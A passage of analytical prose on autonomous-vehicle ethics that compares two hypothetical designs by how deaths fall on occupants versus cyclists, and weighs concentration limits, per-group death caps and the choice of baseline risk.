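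The manufacturer has a reason to prefer design 2, because its customers are the occupants rather than the cyclists. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* reports a similar conflict in six online studies. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred for themselves cars that protected passengers regardless of the harm to others. They also disapproved of regulations that would enforce the sacrifice. If a car's objective reflects what its buyers want, the gain from failing is highest where the victims are outside the car.

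A concentration limit of k = 2 would rule out design 2, because cyclists account for 25% of deaths under human drivers and 70% under design 2, which is 2.8 times as much. But a limit on shares alone would accept a version of design 2 that killed another 400 occupants, because cyclists would then account for only half of the deaths. Capping each group's deaths at the number it suffers under human drivers avoids this problem. That cap would rule out design 2 and allow design 1.

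Someone still has to choose the baseline. Human driving may already expose cyclists to more danger than they should have to accept, and a limit based on it would preserve that danger. A limit based on distance traveled would allow the same risk per kilometer for cyclists and car occupants, even though cyclists have much less protection in a crash. To meet it, the cars might have to drive cautiously enough around cyclists to slow traffic considerably, or put their own passengers at more risk.
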